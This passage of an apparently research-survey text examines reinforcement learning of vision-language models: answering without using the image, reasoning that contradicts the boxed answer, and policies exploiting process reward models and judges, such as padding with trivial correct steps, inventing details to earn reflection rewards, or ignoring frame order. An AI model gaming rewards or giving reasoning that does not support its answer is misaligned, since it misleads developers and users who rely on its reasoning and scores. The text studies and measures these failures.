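Pair accuracy can fall for reasons other than poorer vision. The three gray-canvas runs each lost 45 to 51 named-point pairs that the untrained model had solved. On 39 of the 40 questions that all three got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. In 14 of those cases, they answered 1 when the correct answer was −1. Geometry problems usually ask for lengths and angles, which are positive, so training may have discouraged negative answers. The study doesn't test this explanation, but a developer who sees pair accuracy fall should look at the wrong answers before concluding that the model can no longer detect the points.

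### Losing grounding in a long run

Longer training with real images made the models worse at finding named points. Ye and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Geometry3K for 400 steps in two independent runs. This time they also updated the vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process.

| Step | Benchmark accuracy, run 1 | Benchmark accuracy, run 2 | Named-point pairs, run 1 | Named-point pairs, run 2 |
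|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.477 | 0.465 |
| 200 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.447 |
| 300 | 0.464 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| 400 | 0.436 | 0.453 | 0.407 | 0.413 |

At the end of training, benchmark accuracy was still about two and a half times its starting value, but pair accuracy had fallen below where it started. The drops in the two runs, 0.048 and 0.042, are small, but both 95% intervals exclude zero. The paper calls this loss "grounding corrosion". A developer who tracked only the benchmark would have chosen the checkpoint at step 200, where pair accuracy was about the same as before training, and would have missed the later decline.

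The cause is unclear. Compared with the 100-step runs, these runs were longer, trained the vision encoder, used unfiltered data and added a format reward. Any of these changes could have contributed, and there was no 400-step blind run for comparison.

Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 benchmark answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, for a net gain of three correct answers.

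### Training on tasks that require looking

If a model can earn reward without looking, one remedy is to change the training questions so that it can't. Ye and colleagues set two conditions for such questions. A correct answer must require the image, and the model must sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so that rewards differ within a group. With five responses and a probability p that each one is correct, the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is:

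1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

This is 94% at p = 0.5 but only about 1.5% at p = 0.003, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the new training questions without images.

The training set had 2,880 prompts about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half were discovery questions, and the rest asked only which point satisfies the relation. The images came in pairs that differed in one fact, but the reward scored each response separately, with half the credit for correctness and half for format. The vision encoder stayed frozen. The main test used more crowded plots, with 20 points.

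On this test, discovery accuracy rose from 0.425 to 0.740 after 30 steps and 0.875 after 100. A second seed reached 0.895. On pairs like the K8 example, the model got both answers right for 14 of 50 pairs before training and 40 afterward. When gray canvases replaced the images at test time, accuracy was zero. With the same checkpoint, accuracy also rose from 0.768 to 0.948 on the 600 named-point pairs, which the researchers built before the training set.

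The training reward would have been a poor guide to when to stop. It passed 0.97 by step 13, but accuracy on a separate set of 20-point plots rose from 0.675 at step 10 to 0.800 at step 30 and 0.910 at step 100. The training plots had fewer points, so the model could answer nearly all of them while it still made many errors on crowded ones.

Blind training, which used gray canvases in place of the images, produced almost none of this gain on the same questions. After 30 steps, accuracy on real test images had risen by an average of 0.321 over four seeds for models trained with real images, and had fallen by 0.033 for the blind models. The researchers did not continue the blind runs to step 100. By design, the blind models earned almost no reward for correct answers, at most about 5%, so they had little to learn from. The comparison confirms that these questions have no shortcut that avoids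 the image, but it can't show what a model learns when it has both an image and a shortcut.

In a third set of runs, the researchers kept the images and added a caption to each training prompt. The model could often read the answer from the caption. These models earned as much reward as the models without captions and got 97% to 99% of training answers correct by step 30. When tested with images alone, they gained only 0.120 on discovery, compared with 0.323 for the same three seeds without captions. A shortcut in the prompt can therefore displace much of the visual learning, even when the image is present and the reward is high.

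Training only on such plots has a drawback. The researchers also mixed them with ordinary questions from ViRL39K, a public collection of visual reasoning problems, and trained one 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture for 30 steps. Here they measured the discovery gain on the separate set of 20-point plots.

| Share of constructed questions | Discovery gain | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
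| Untrained model | – | 0.509 |
| None | −0.010 | 0.548 |
| One-third | +0.275 | 0.519 |
| Two-thirds | +0.270 | 0.522 |
| All | +0.330 | 0.419 |

A mix with one-third constructed questions was enough for over 80% of the discovery gain, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed slightly above that of the untrained model. With constructed questions alone, accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by 9 points, mostly on multiple-choice questions, which the constructed set did not include.

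All these results come from Qwen2.5-VL models and computer-generated plots. The study tested two other model families on the paired images but did not train them. A program can move one point on a plot and calculate the new answer, which ensures that the answer depends on the image. This isn't guaranteed for photographs, so a developer would have to measure whether each question needs its image before using this method on them. Even on plots, accuracy on cued pairs in a different visual format rose by at most 0.053, far less than on the named-point pairs.

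## Checking whether the reasoning supports the correct answer

A model can use the image and answer correctly while its written reasoning leads to a different answer. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, show a response that derives X = −11 and then gives 10 in the answer box. Because 10 matches the answer key, the response gets the full reward, and training makes both the derivation of −11 and the answer 10 more likely. They use the term reasoning-answer inconsistency for reasoning that contradicts the final answer or doesn't justify it.

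A reward for the answer alone can favor responses whose reasoning doesn't support the answer if the model's direct answers are better than its reasoning. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before any training, averaged 64.2% on seven spatial benchmarks when it answered directly and 59.7% when a prompt asked it to reason first. A policy that must write reasoning can then earn more reward by ignoring the reasoning's conclusion and giving its direct answer. *Faithful GRPO* doesn't test this explanation, but a finding in *CORA* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fits it. When the reasoning and the final answer were inconsistent, the final answer was correct more often than the reasoning's conclusion.

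### Reliability-conditioned accuracy

To measure the problem, Jia and colleagues subtract the correct but inconsistent responses from accuracy:

reliability-conditioned accuracy = accuracy − share of all responses that are correct but inconsistent

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B for two epochs on ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems, with a reward for correct answers. They then tested it on 500 items from each of five benchmarks, three on mathematics (MathVision, MathVista and WeMath) and two on a broader range of subjects (MMMU and MMMU-Pro).

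| | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| After training | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Of the 2,500 responses, about 115 more were correct after training, and the number that were correct but inconsistent rose by about the same amount, from 43 to 155. These totals don't show that the newly correct answers are the inconsistent ones, because training may also have made the reasoning inconsistent on questions that the model already answered correctly. Only a question-by-question comparison could distinguish the two.

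Average reliability-conditioned accuracy, a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy, peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Ordinary accuracy was higher at the end than at the start, so a developer who looked only at that would have had little reason to stop early. The change in reliability-conditioned accuracy also differed between benchmarks, with a rise from 67.2% to 70.8% on MathVista and a fall from 52.6% to 48.2% on MMMU.

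For someone who needs only the answers, the gain is still 4.6 percentage points. The stricter figure matters to people who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer or to learn how to solve the problem.

### Running the check

Jia and colleagues give a judge model the whole response and divide its task into four steps:

1. Extract the conclusion that the reasoning reaches.
2. Extract the final answer from the box. If it is an option letter and the prompt lists the options, replace the letter with the option's content.
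3. Compare the two, ignoring differences such as a missing unit or another way of writing the same number.
4. Return "N/A" if the response has no valid answer. These cases don't count as inconsistent.

In the example above, the judge extracts −11 and 10 and marks the response inconsistent. The final answer matches the answer key, so the response counts as correct but inconsistent.

Jia and colleagues read samples of the verdicts and found two recurring errors. Sometimes the options appear only in the image, so a judge that sees only text can't match the letter "B" to the shape the reasoning describes. The judge can also mistake a provisional answer for the conclusion if the model's later correction is brief. A developer can reduce the first error by adding the option text to the judge's input, and can check for the second by reading the flagged responses. In this experiment, those would be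 about 155 correct responses from the trained model.

The paper gives no error rates for the judge. Other evidence suggests that judges apply this kind of check fairly consistently. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) had three judge models from different developers assess the same responses. All three agreed on 89% to 94% of the responses, depending on the benchmark, although they could still make the same errors.

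### Other measurements of inconsistency

Several other studies find inconsistency after rewarding multimodal models for correct answers. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics and video questions, and *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used questions about what a person in a video should do next. The table gives the share of all responses, right or wrong, that each study counted as inconsistent. "Before" means before reinforcement learning.

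| Study and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, five benchmarks | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Kancheti and colleagues, seven spatial benchmarks | 7.4% | 26.1% |
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU (video) | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, SEED-Bench-R1 (video) | – | 42.1% |

All of these models have 7 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. The increases Huang and colleagues found are small, and their human check covered only 50 responses per benchmark. In that check, experts found three more inconsistent responses after training than before on MathVista, and two more on MMVU.

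Inconsistency rates are hard to compare across studies because the judges and definitions differ. Cao and colleagues count a response as inconsistent if its reasoning reaches no conclusion. By that definition, a 2-billion-parameter model was inconsistent on 100% of visual puzzles after training, while four models of 2 to 7 billion parameters had rates of 8% to 18% on simpler perception questions. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) reports about 25% on two visual tasks, but it compares the advantage of a piece of reasoning with the advantages of several answers sampled from it. Random sampling can give the reasoning and an answer advantages of opposite sign even if the text contains no contradiction.

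The increase also varies between training runs. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues report another run on ViRL from the same starting model, in which inconsistency reached only 8.2% and reliability-conditioned accuracy rose from 47.2% to 49.9%. They do not explain why this run ended so differently from the main one. Zhao and colleagues also found that consistency generally declined during training, but changing the random seed sometimes had a larger effect than changing the training data.

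No published study appears to show that answer-only training on multimodal questions leaves consistency intact. The closest exception comes from Jia and colleagues, who trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of text-only school mathematics problems. Accuracy on the five multimodal benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, while inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. An answer-only reward therefore doesn't always reduce consistency. The two datasets differ in much more than the presence of images, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

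Zhao and colleagues also found that four commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent than the open models they tested. This suggests the problem is avoidable, but the comparison doesn't show how to avoid it because it doesn't isolate any part of the commercial models' training.

Inconsistency between reasoning and answer can also lead to wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that on MMVU, 18.4% of responses from Video-R1, an open video model, had correct reasoning but a wrong final answer, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a correct answer. In the main experiment by Jia and colleagues, about two-thirds of the trained model's inconsistent responses had wrong answers. Reliability-conditioned accuracy doesn't separate these responses from others with wrong answers, so it helps to report the overall inconsistency rate too.

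### Scoring each step of the reasoning

Jia and colleagues tested three ways to add a reward for reasoning to the reward of 1 for a correct answer. All runs used the same starting model, data and number of epochs.

| Added reward | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
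| Separate judge scores | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| Groupwise ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

The process reward model in this experiment, which has 7 billion parameters, labels each reasoning step true or false, and the added reward is the share of steps labeled true. This reward kept inconsistency low, but accuracy barely rose above its level before training, 49.0%. Jia and colleagues suggest that the policy's responses became too different from those the process reward model was trained on.

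The formula may also have contributed, because it adds the step score whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong answer with every step approved gets a total reward of 1, the same as a correct answer with every step rejected. The process reward model scores only the reasoning, not the boxed answer, so it can approve a sound derivation even if the boxed answer contradicts it.

Process reward models have worked better for choosing among finished responses than for training. *VisualPRM* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter process reward model to select from several responses by InternVL2.5-78B, which raised that model's results on seven benchmarks by 5.9 points. During training, however, the policy can learn to produce whatever steps score well. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), policies quickly learned to do this, and their responses became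 shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers then changed the reward to respond to drops in the score from one step to the next.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes policies that also exploit step scores, by adding many correct but irrelevant steps. If the score is an average over steps, a response with one false step in five scores 0.8, and adding five trivial true steps raises it to 0.9. The score also depends on where one step ends and the next begins. *ViLBench* (2025) finds that process reward models can do harm when this division is unclear, and that those trained on mathematics do poorly on questions that depend heavily on the image.

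*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar failure in a multimodal model trained to edit videos. A judge rewarded individual turns for behavior such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work. After update 30, this process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The model overused the rewarded behavior, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it delivered a result, compared with 0.3% when only the result earned reward. Reducing the weight of the process reward during training largely fixed this. The average score on three of the task types was then 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding results alone.

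### Ranking the correct responses

For the other two rewards in the experiment by Jia and colleagues, the judge was gpt-oss-20b, an open text-only model. With separate scores, it grades each response from 0 to 1 by itself. With groupwise ranking, it sees all the correct responses to a prompt together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. A program converts the tiers into a score for each response:

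raw score = (correct responses ranked lower + ½ × other correct responses in the same tier) ÷ (number of correct responses − 1)

The program then subtracts the mean raw score, which gives a ranking reward between −0.5 and +0.5. Suppose the policy produces eight responses and four of them, A, B, C and D, are correct. The judge puts A in the first tier, B and C in the second, and D in the third because it derives −11 but gives 10 as its boxed answer.

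| Response | Raw score | Ranking reward | Total reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.79 |
| B and C | (1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.89 |
| D | (0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Four wrong responses | – | – | 0 | −0.89 |

With the answer-only reward, all four correct responses would have an advantage of +1. With ranking, training strongly reinforces A and no longer reinforces D. Every correct response still earns at least 0.5, so a wrong answer can't score higher than a correct one through more elegant reasoning.

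Unlike the answer-only reward, ranking provides a training signal when all eight responses in a group are correct. Some of the higher accuracy may come from using these groups. But in these groups, GRPO turns even a slight preference by the judge into full-sized advantages.

Reliability-conditioned accuracy was 2.4 points higher with groupwise ranking than with separate judge scores. A difference of that size between two separate samples of 2,500 items would be within the margin of error, and the paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds. However, four versions of the ranking reward, with different formulas for converting tiers into scores, reached 53.2% to 54.7%, all above the 52.3% from separate scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because only the ranking prompt includes the reference answer.

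Jia and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to stability. They computed the rewards for the same responses four times, and the average variance was 0.016 with ranking and 0.026 with separate scores. Part of this difference arises because wrong responses always get a ranking reward of zero. Ranking also needs at most one judge call per prompt, compared with eight for separate scores.

The paper doesn't name the model that judged consistency in the final evaluation, so readers can't tell whether it was also gpt-oss-20b. If it was, the policy may have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge accepts. The rise in ordinary accuracy from 53.6% to 55.9% doesn't depend on a judge.

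### Coherent reasoning about the wrong picture

The judge that supplied these rewards does not receive the image. For separate scores, it is instructed not to penalize a claim that could plausibly come from the image unless the text contradicts it. Suppose a chart shows sales of 60 in 2019 and 20 in 2018. A response that reads these values as 40 and 35 and concludes that sales were higher in 2019 is correct and consistent, although both readings are wrong. Neither the reward, which favors coherent reasoning, nor reliability-conditioned accuracy detects the false readings.

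Kancheti and colleagues used a text-only judge to check whether the reasoning led to the answer, and a judge with access to the image to check each sentence that made a visual claim. After ordinary GRPO, the reasoning did not lead to the answer in 26.1% of responses, and on average only 72.7% of the checked sentences described the image correctly.

The researchers then trained a second model with minimum targets for consistency and visual accuracy, and increased the weight of either one when it fell below its target. Inconsistency dropped to 1.7%, the share of correct sentences rose to 86.0%, and answer accuracy rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. They used GPT-5.4 for the evaluation and a different model for the training rewards, which makes it less likely that the policy had only learned to score well with the reward model.

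During training, they scored consistency only for correct answers. Otherwise, the policy could have earned reward by reasoning coherently toward a wrong answer. Even with that precaution, a consistency reward can encourage shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers with consistent reasoning. Some of their training questions came with a hint, either a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which could be right or misleading. The model came to rely on the helpful hints, which made it easy to be correct and consistent without learning to check hints against the image.

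The consistency reward in *CORA* comes from a small text classifier, which needs much less compute than a large judge. Across four models and five benchmarks, the reward lowered inconsistency in 17 of 20 cases and raised accuracy in 15. Most of the exceptions were in the two smaller models, and Cao and colleagues attribute them to those models' incomplete or empty reasoning.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

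Consistent reasoning may still not influence the answer, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write an argument for it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats the effect of the reasoning on the answer as a separate property. Developers can test for this effect by changing or removing the reasoning and having the model answer again. In earlier work reviewed in *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), answers often stayed the same when researchers cut the reasoning short.

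Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning of five open models with a short, uninformative sentence. The change in accuracy ranged from −2.3 to +6.2 points across five spatial benchmarks, so the models lost little without their reasoning and sometimes did better.

Another test started each model's reasoning with a false statement. The models that still answered correctly most often were also the most inconsistent, because their reasoning followed the false statement but their final answers followed the image. Rewarding consistency alone could make such models easier to mislead.

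## Repairing the reward and choosing when to intervene

Neither an answer key nor a check that the reasoning fits the answer shows whether the model read the image correctly. Rewarding visual evidence as well could help, but it requires a verifier for visual claims, and the policy may learn to exploit that verifier too.

### Rewarding visual evidence

Yao and colleagues tried two versions of such a reward. Both build on their answer-aware reward, which scores the decision to answer or refuse and the overlap with a reference answer. For the keyword version, a large model first listed what each training image shows, with an average of 19 objects, people, actions and attributes per image. The program then calculates:

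reward = answer-aware reward + 0.75 × √(share of the list mentioned) − 1.6 × share of unsupported words

A word is unsupported if it appears in neither the list nor the reference answer. Very short and very common words don't count.

Naming five of 19 listed items adds about 0.38 to the reward, while the length penalty subtracts only 0.05. It also lowers the share of unsupported words. The program doesn't check what the response says about the items, so a response that puts the knife in the wrong person's hand can score as well as an accurate one. A true detail that neither text mentions lowers the reward.

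On the clean safety data, the reward hacking rate (RHR) was higher with the keyword terms at every model size.

| Parameters | Answer-aware reward | With keyword evidence | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% | 2.2 |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% | 3.4 |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% | 2.7 |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% | 2.2 |

In the other version, Qwen3-VL-235B checks the response's main claims against the image. A grounded response gains 1 point, a partly grounded one gains 0.25, and an ungrounded one loses 1. On chart questions, this version lowered the RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%.

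Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only when the verifier is reliable, but their two experiments also differed in task. They used the keyword verifier on safety questions and the judge on charts, where claims about labels and values are probably easier to check. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, also graded the final chart results, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from it would do better on the test too.

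The differences are also small. With 320 test items, the margin of error on each rise in the table is 5 to 7 points. If the keyword terms had no effect, the rate would still rise at all four sizes about one time in 16. The average rise of 2.6 points is slightly below its margin of about 3. The strongest evidence comes from the data with ambiguous requests, where the RHR of the 2-billion-parameter model was 30.6% without the keyword terms and 36.7% with them. On 512 items, that difference of 6.1 points just exceeds its margin of 5.8. For charts, the paper doesn't give the size of the test set, and confirming a drop of 1.5 points with separate samples would take about 2,900 questions per model.

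The keyword terms therefore probably do some harm, and the judge's benefit is unproven. Yao and colleagues could separate the effect of the verifier from that of the task by running both versions on both tasks and grading the results with a different judge.

A verifier that can't see the image is a doubtful choice for checking visual evidence. In *Reflect to Inform* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a reflection after its initial reasoning and is rewarded if a text-only model decides that the reflection shows an attempt to look at the image again. It could earn this reward by inventing a detail that it claims to have overlooked. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on MathVerse from 49.6% to 52.5%, but the training also rewarded correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that the reflection reward helped.

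### Why answer rewards train perception less

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of verifier reliability because it compares several verifiers on the same task. The researchers trained two models with about 2 billion parameters on pictures of Sudoku puzzles and of graphs whose connected points must have different colors. Each model first transcribes the picture and then solves the puzzle, so a program can check each step. To measure reasoning by itself, the researchers gave the models the correct transcription.

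Rewarding correct solutions improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reward's stronger correlation with correct reasoning (0.65 to 1.00) than with correct transcription (0.34 to 0.43). A model can transcribe a graph correctly but receive no reward because of one coloring mistake, or miss a connection and still receive the full reward because its coloring happens to be valid. If both responses are in the same group, GRPO reinforces the faulty transcription.

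The researchers measured reasoning here against the model's own transcription, which partly explains the contrast between the correlations. If the model misreads a Sudoku, the transcribed puzzle may have no solution, and then its reasoning counts as wrong too.

The transcription also makes up only about 2% of the response, so it might have too little weight in training. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave its words more weight in the GRPO update for one model on graph coloring. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to between 13.2% and 17.8%, depending on the weight. More weight doesn't help if the reward poorly distinguishes right transcriptions from wrong ones.

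They then rewarded the transcription directly:

reward = α × transcription correct + (1 − α) × solution correct

The table gives the share of puzzles solved from the picture.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Solution reward only | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, Qwen3-VL | 10.2% | 18.8% | 22.4% |
| Graph coloring, InternVL3.5 | 15.8% | 20.6% | 22.6% |
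| Sudoku, Qwen3-VL | 18.4% | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Sudoku, InternVL3.5 | 14.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The gains are less certain than they look because each test has only 500 puzzles, which gives a margin of error of 5 to 6 points on the difference between two models. The last column also shows only the best of four values of α, and in one case even that value did worse than the solution reward alone. A larger α generally improved perception but weakened reasoning, so the perception reward should supplement the solution reward without dominating it.

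Outside such puzzles, developers rarely have a correct transcription to compare with. Wu and colleagues therefore tried substitutes, including a Gemini model as judge and a self-check in which the policy tries to solve the puzzle from its own transcription. These are the results for Qwen3-VL on graph coloring with α at 0.5.

| Added perception reward | Correlation with correct transcription | Transcription accuracy | Puzzles solved |
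|---|---|---|---|
| None (solution reward only) | 0.35 | 22.6% | 18.8% |
| Self-check, one attempt | 0.32 | 21.8% | 18.4% |
| Gemini judge | 0.96 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| Exact comparison | 1.00 | 25.4% | 22.4% |

The differences are again within sampling error, but their order matches that of the correlations, which modestly supports the view that reliability matters. Similarity scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, correlated with correct transcription at about 0 to 0.08, so they would have added mostly noise.

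A developer can calculate this correlation before training by having people check the visual claims in a few hundred of the policy's responses. The correlation can fall during training if the policy starts producing responses that the verifier overrates, so the developer should recalculate it on responses from later checkpoints.

The benefit was small on real images. Compared with reinforcement learning on answers alone, also using a 30-billion-parameter model to judge perception raised accuracy from 27.4% to 28.7% on part of MathVerse and from 24.2% to 25.1% on MMMU-Pro. Accuracy on HallusionBench stayed at 63.6%.

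### Perception gates

Perception can also control how much the policy learns from each question. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, had GPT-4.1 write a checklist for every training question, made up of simple questions about the image with short, known answers. Their method, PEARL, works as follows:

1. The policy answers the checklist five times, and a program calculates the average share of correct answers.
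2. If this perception score is zero, training skips the main question.
3. Otherwise, the policy answers the main question five times. The program multiplies the resulting advantages by the perception score, or by 0.5 if the score is higher than that.
4. The checklist answers also earn reward of their own, with a weight of 0.1 in the update.

Naming objects earns no reward here, because each checklist question has a specific answer. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic.

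| Model | Before training | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.6 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

PEARL beat ordinary GRPO on all four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which GRPO made slightly worse. On DynaMath, which tests variations of the same problems, that model's score still fell from 50.1 to 47.8 with PEARL, compared with 45.7 with GRPO.

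The gate probably explains little of this improvement, because it closes only if every checklist answer is wrong. A policy that guessed on four checklist questions, with a one-in-four chance of getting each right, would pass 99.7% of the time. The perception score also applies to the question as a whole, so two responses that reach the right answer get the same advantage even if one reads the diagram and the other guesses.

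Experiments with parts of the method also suggest that training on the checklists provides most of the benefit. For the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the checklist reward to GRPO raised the average from 44.2 to 45.8. Changing the filter for training questions and removing the KL penalty raised it to 46.7, and adding the gate and the multiplier raised it to 47.9. When Zhang and colleagues set the weight of the checklist reward to zero, the average was only 44.8. Longer checklists based on detailed image descriptions gave an average of only 45.5, so the quality of the questions seems to matter more than their number.

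The comparison with GRPO is somewhat uneven because the checklists contain extra information from GPT-4.1. A developer without a strong model to write checklists would need to get that information from human annotators or existing labels.

### Penalizing answers that ignore frame order

In video, a model can recognize every object and still ignore the order of events. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a penalty for correct answers that stay the same when the frames are in random order:

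reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format − λ × (correct and unchanged)

Each term in the formula is 1 or 0, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The test has 640 five-option questions about the order or progression of events. They come from NExT-QA, a collection of questions about everyday videos, and Xu kept them out of training.

Without a penalty, about 75% to 78% of answers stayed the same under shuffling early in training. This share rose sharply between about steps 16 and 24, then leveled off near 91%. A second run with a different seed followed almost the same curve.

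Shuffling leaves every frame intact, so a model that looks at all of them can still give the same answer, and an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped watching the video, as Xu describes it. The share of unchanged answers also rises when a model gets better at questions that don't depend on frame order, because it then answers correctly both times. Comparing accuracy on the shuffled videos before and after the rise would help show how much of it comes from this harmless improvement.

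The next table shows the results with and without a penalty, averaged over the later checkpoints. The last two columns are calculated from the others by subtraction.

| λ | Accuracy | Unchanged answers | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

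The stronger penalty reduced the share of unchanged answers by 0.43 and accuracy by 0.27. Xu takes the smaller fall in accuracy as a sign that the penalty removed falsely inflated accuracy and left answers that depend on the video.

The result looks less favorable in the other columns. The share of answers that were correct and unchanged fell by 0.40, but the share that were correct and changed rose by only 0.13, so the share of wrong answers rose by 0.27. The penalty therefore produced about two additional errors for each additional correct answer that depended on frame order.

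The reward formula may have caused some of these errors. With the penalty λ at 1, a correct answer that doesn't change when the frames are reordered earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With λ at 2, the correct answer earns −1. Training therefore favors a wrong answer on any question that the model can answer from the frames in any order. Setting λ below 0.9 would give correct answers a higher reward than wrong ones.

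### Whether the lost accuracy was real

The lost accuracy was spurious only if those questions require frame order and the model had been answering them correctly without using it. Other evidence suggests that many NExT-QA questions don't require frame order.

Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, tested models on 300 temporal questions from NExT-QA and on two other sets. In 38 of 41 comparisons, the 95% interval for the advantage of ordered over shuffled frames included zero. They also point out that shuffled frames can still reveal the order of events, since a half-eaten cake must come after a whole one. A model can therefore reason correctly about time and still give the same answer when the frames are shuffled.

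The problem extends beyond NExT-QA. *What Happens When* (2025) finds that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were out of order. *Lost in Time* (2024) reports that the video model Tarsier-34B scored 67.6% on MVBench with ordered frames and 61.2% with shuffled ones.

At least part of Xu's accuracy loss was therefore probably real. A correct answer from unordered frames is still correct, and for most users a model that gets 55% of questions right is worse than one that gets 82%. To find out whether the models learned anything useful about time from the penalty, a developer could test the same checkpoints on questions that require frame order. *Lost in Time* introduces TVBench to provide such questions. Tarsier-34B scored 55.5% on it with ordered frames and 38.0% with shuffled ones, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. If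 the penalized models did better on TVBench than the unpenalized one, some of the lost accuracy might be acceptable.

A developer can also apply the penalty only to training questions whose answers depend on frame order. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) sets aside questions that a model can answer without frame order, then classifies a question as temporal if GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro answers it correctly with ordered frames and incorrectly with shuffled ones. Repeating the shuffle several times would reduce the number of questions that qualify by luck.

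A bonus avoids giving wrong answers a higher reward, but it may have little effect. *Video-R1* (2025) compares a group of responses to the ordered video with a group of responses to a shuffled version. In the implementation in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every correct response to the ordered video receives an extra 0.3 if that group is at least as accurate as the shuffled one. All correct responses in the group get the same bonus, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes its effect. If four of eight responses are correct and all eight have the right format, a reward of 1.3 for the correct ones produces the same advantages as a reward of 1.

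A bonus has more effect if it differs between responses. In *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026), the policy has to find when an event starts and ends. The method shuffles only the frames near those two moments and bases a reward on how much less probable the policy's reasoning becomes. The reward also depends on how accurately the response locates the event, so the policy can't earn it while neglecting the task.

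### The timing of a penalty

Xu also resumed the unpenalized run from three checkpoints and trained each for 50 more steps with λ set to 1. When the penalty began before the sharp rise, the share of unchanged answers fell to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the share ended at about 0.74 to 0.78, and when it began afterward, the share stayed between about 0.78 and 0.88.

Some of this difference existed from the start, because the late run began near 0.91 and the early run between 0.75 and 0.78. The early penalty still produced the larger drop, at least 0.15 compared with at most 0.13 in the late run.

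Another of Xu's runs doesn't fit the claim that an early penalty prevents the shortcut. With λ at 1 from the first step, the share of unchanged answers still rose to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 within 150 steps. The penalty later reversed much of the rise, which suggests that the late intervention may have needed more than 50 steps. Each penalized run used one seed, so chance could also explain the conflict.

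Intervening early is still reasonable if the penalty is sound, since the policy has had less time to learn the shortcut. But if the penalty itself favors errors, intervening early gives them longer to accumulate. Xu's report on the timing experiment gives the share of unchanged answers but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether intervening early made the answers worse.

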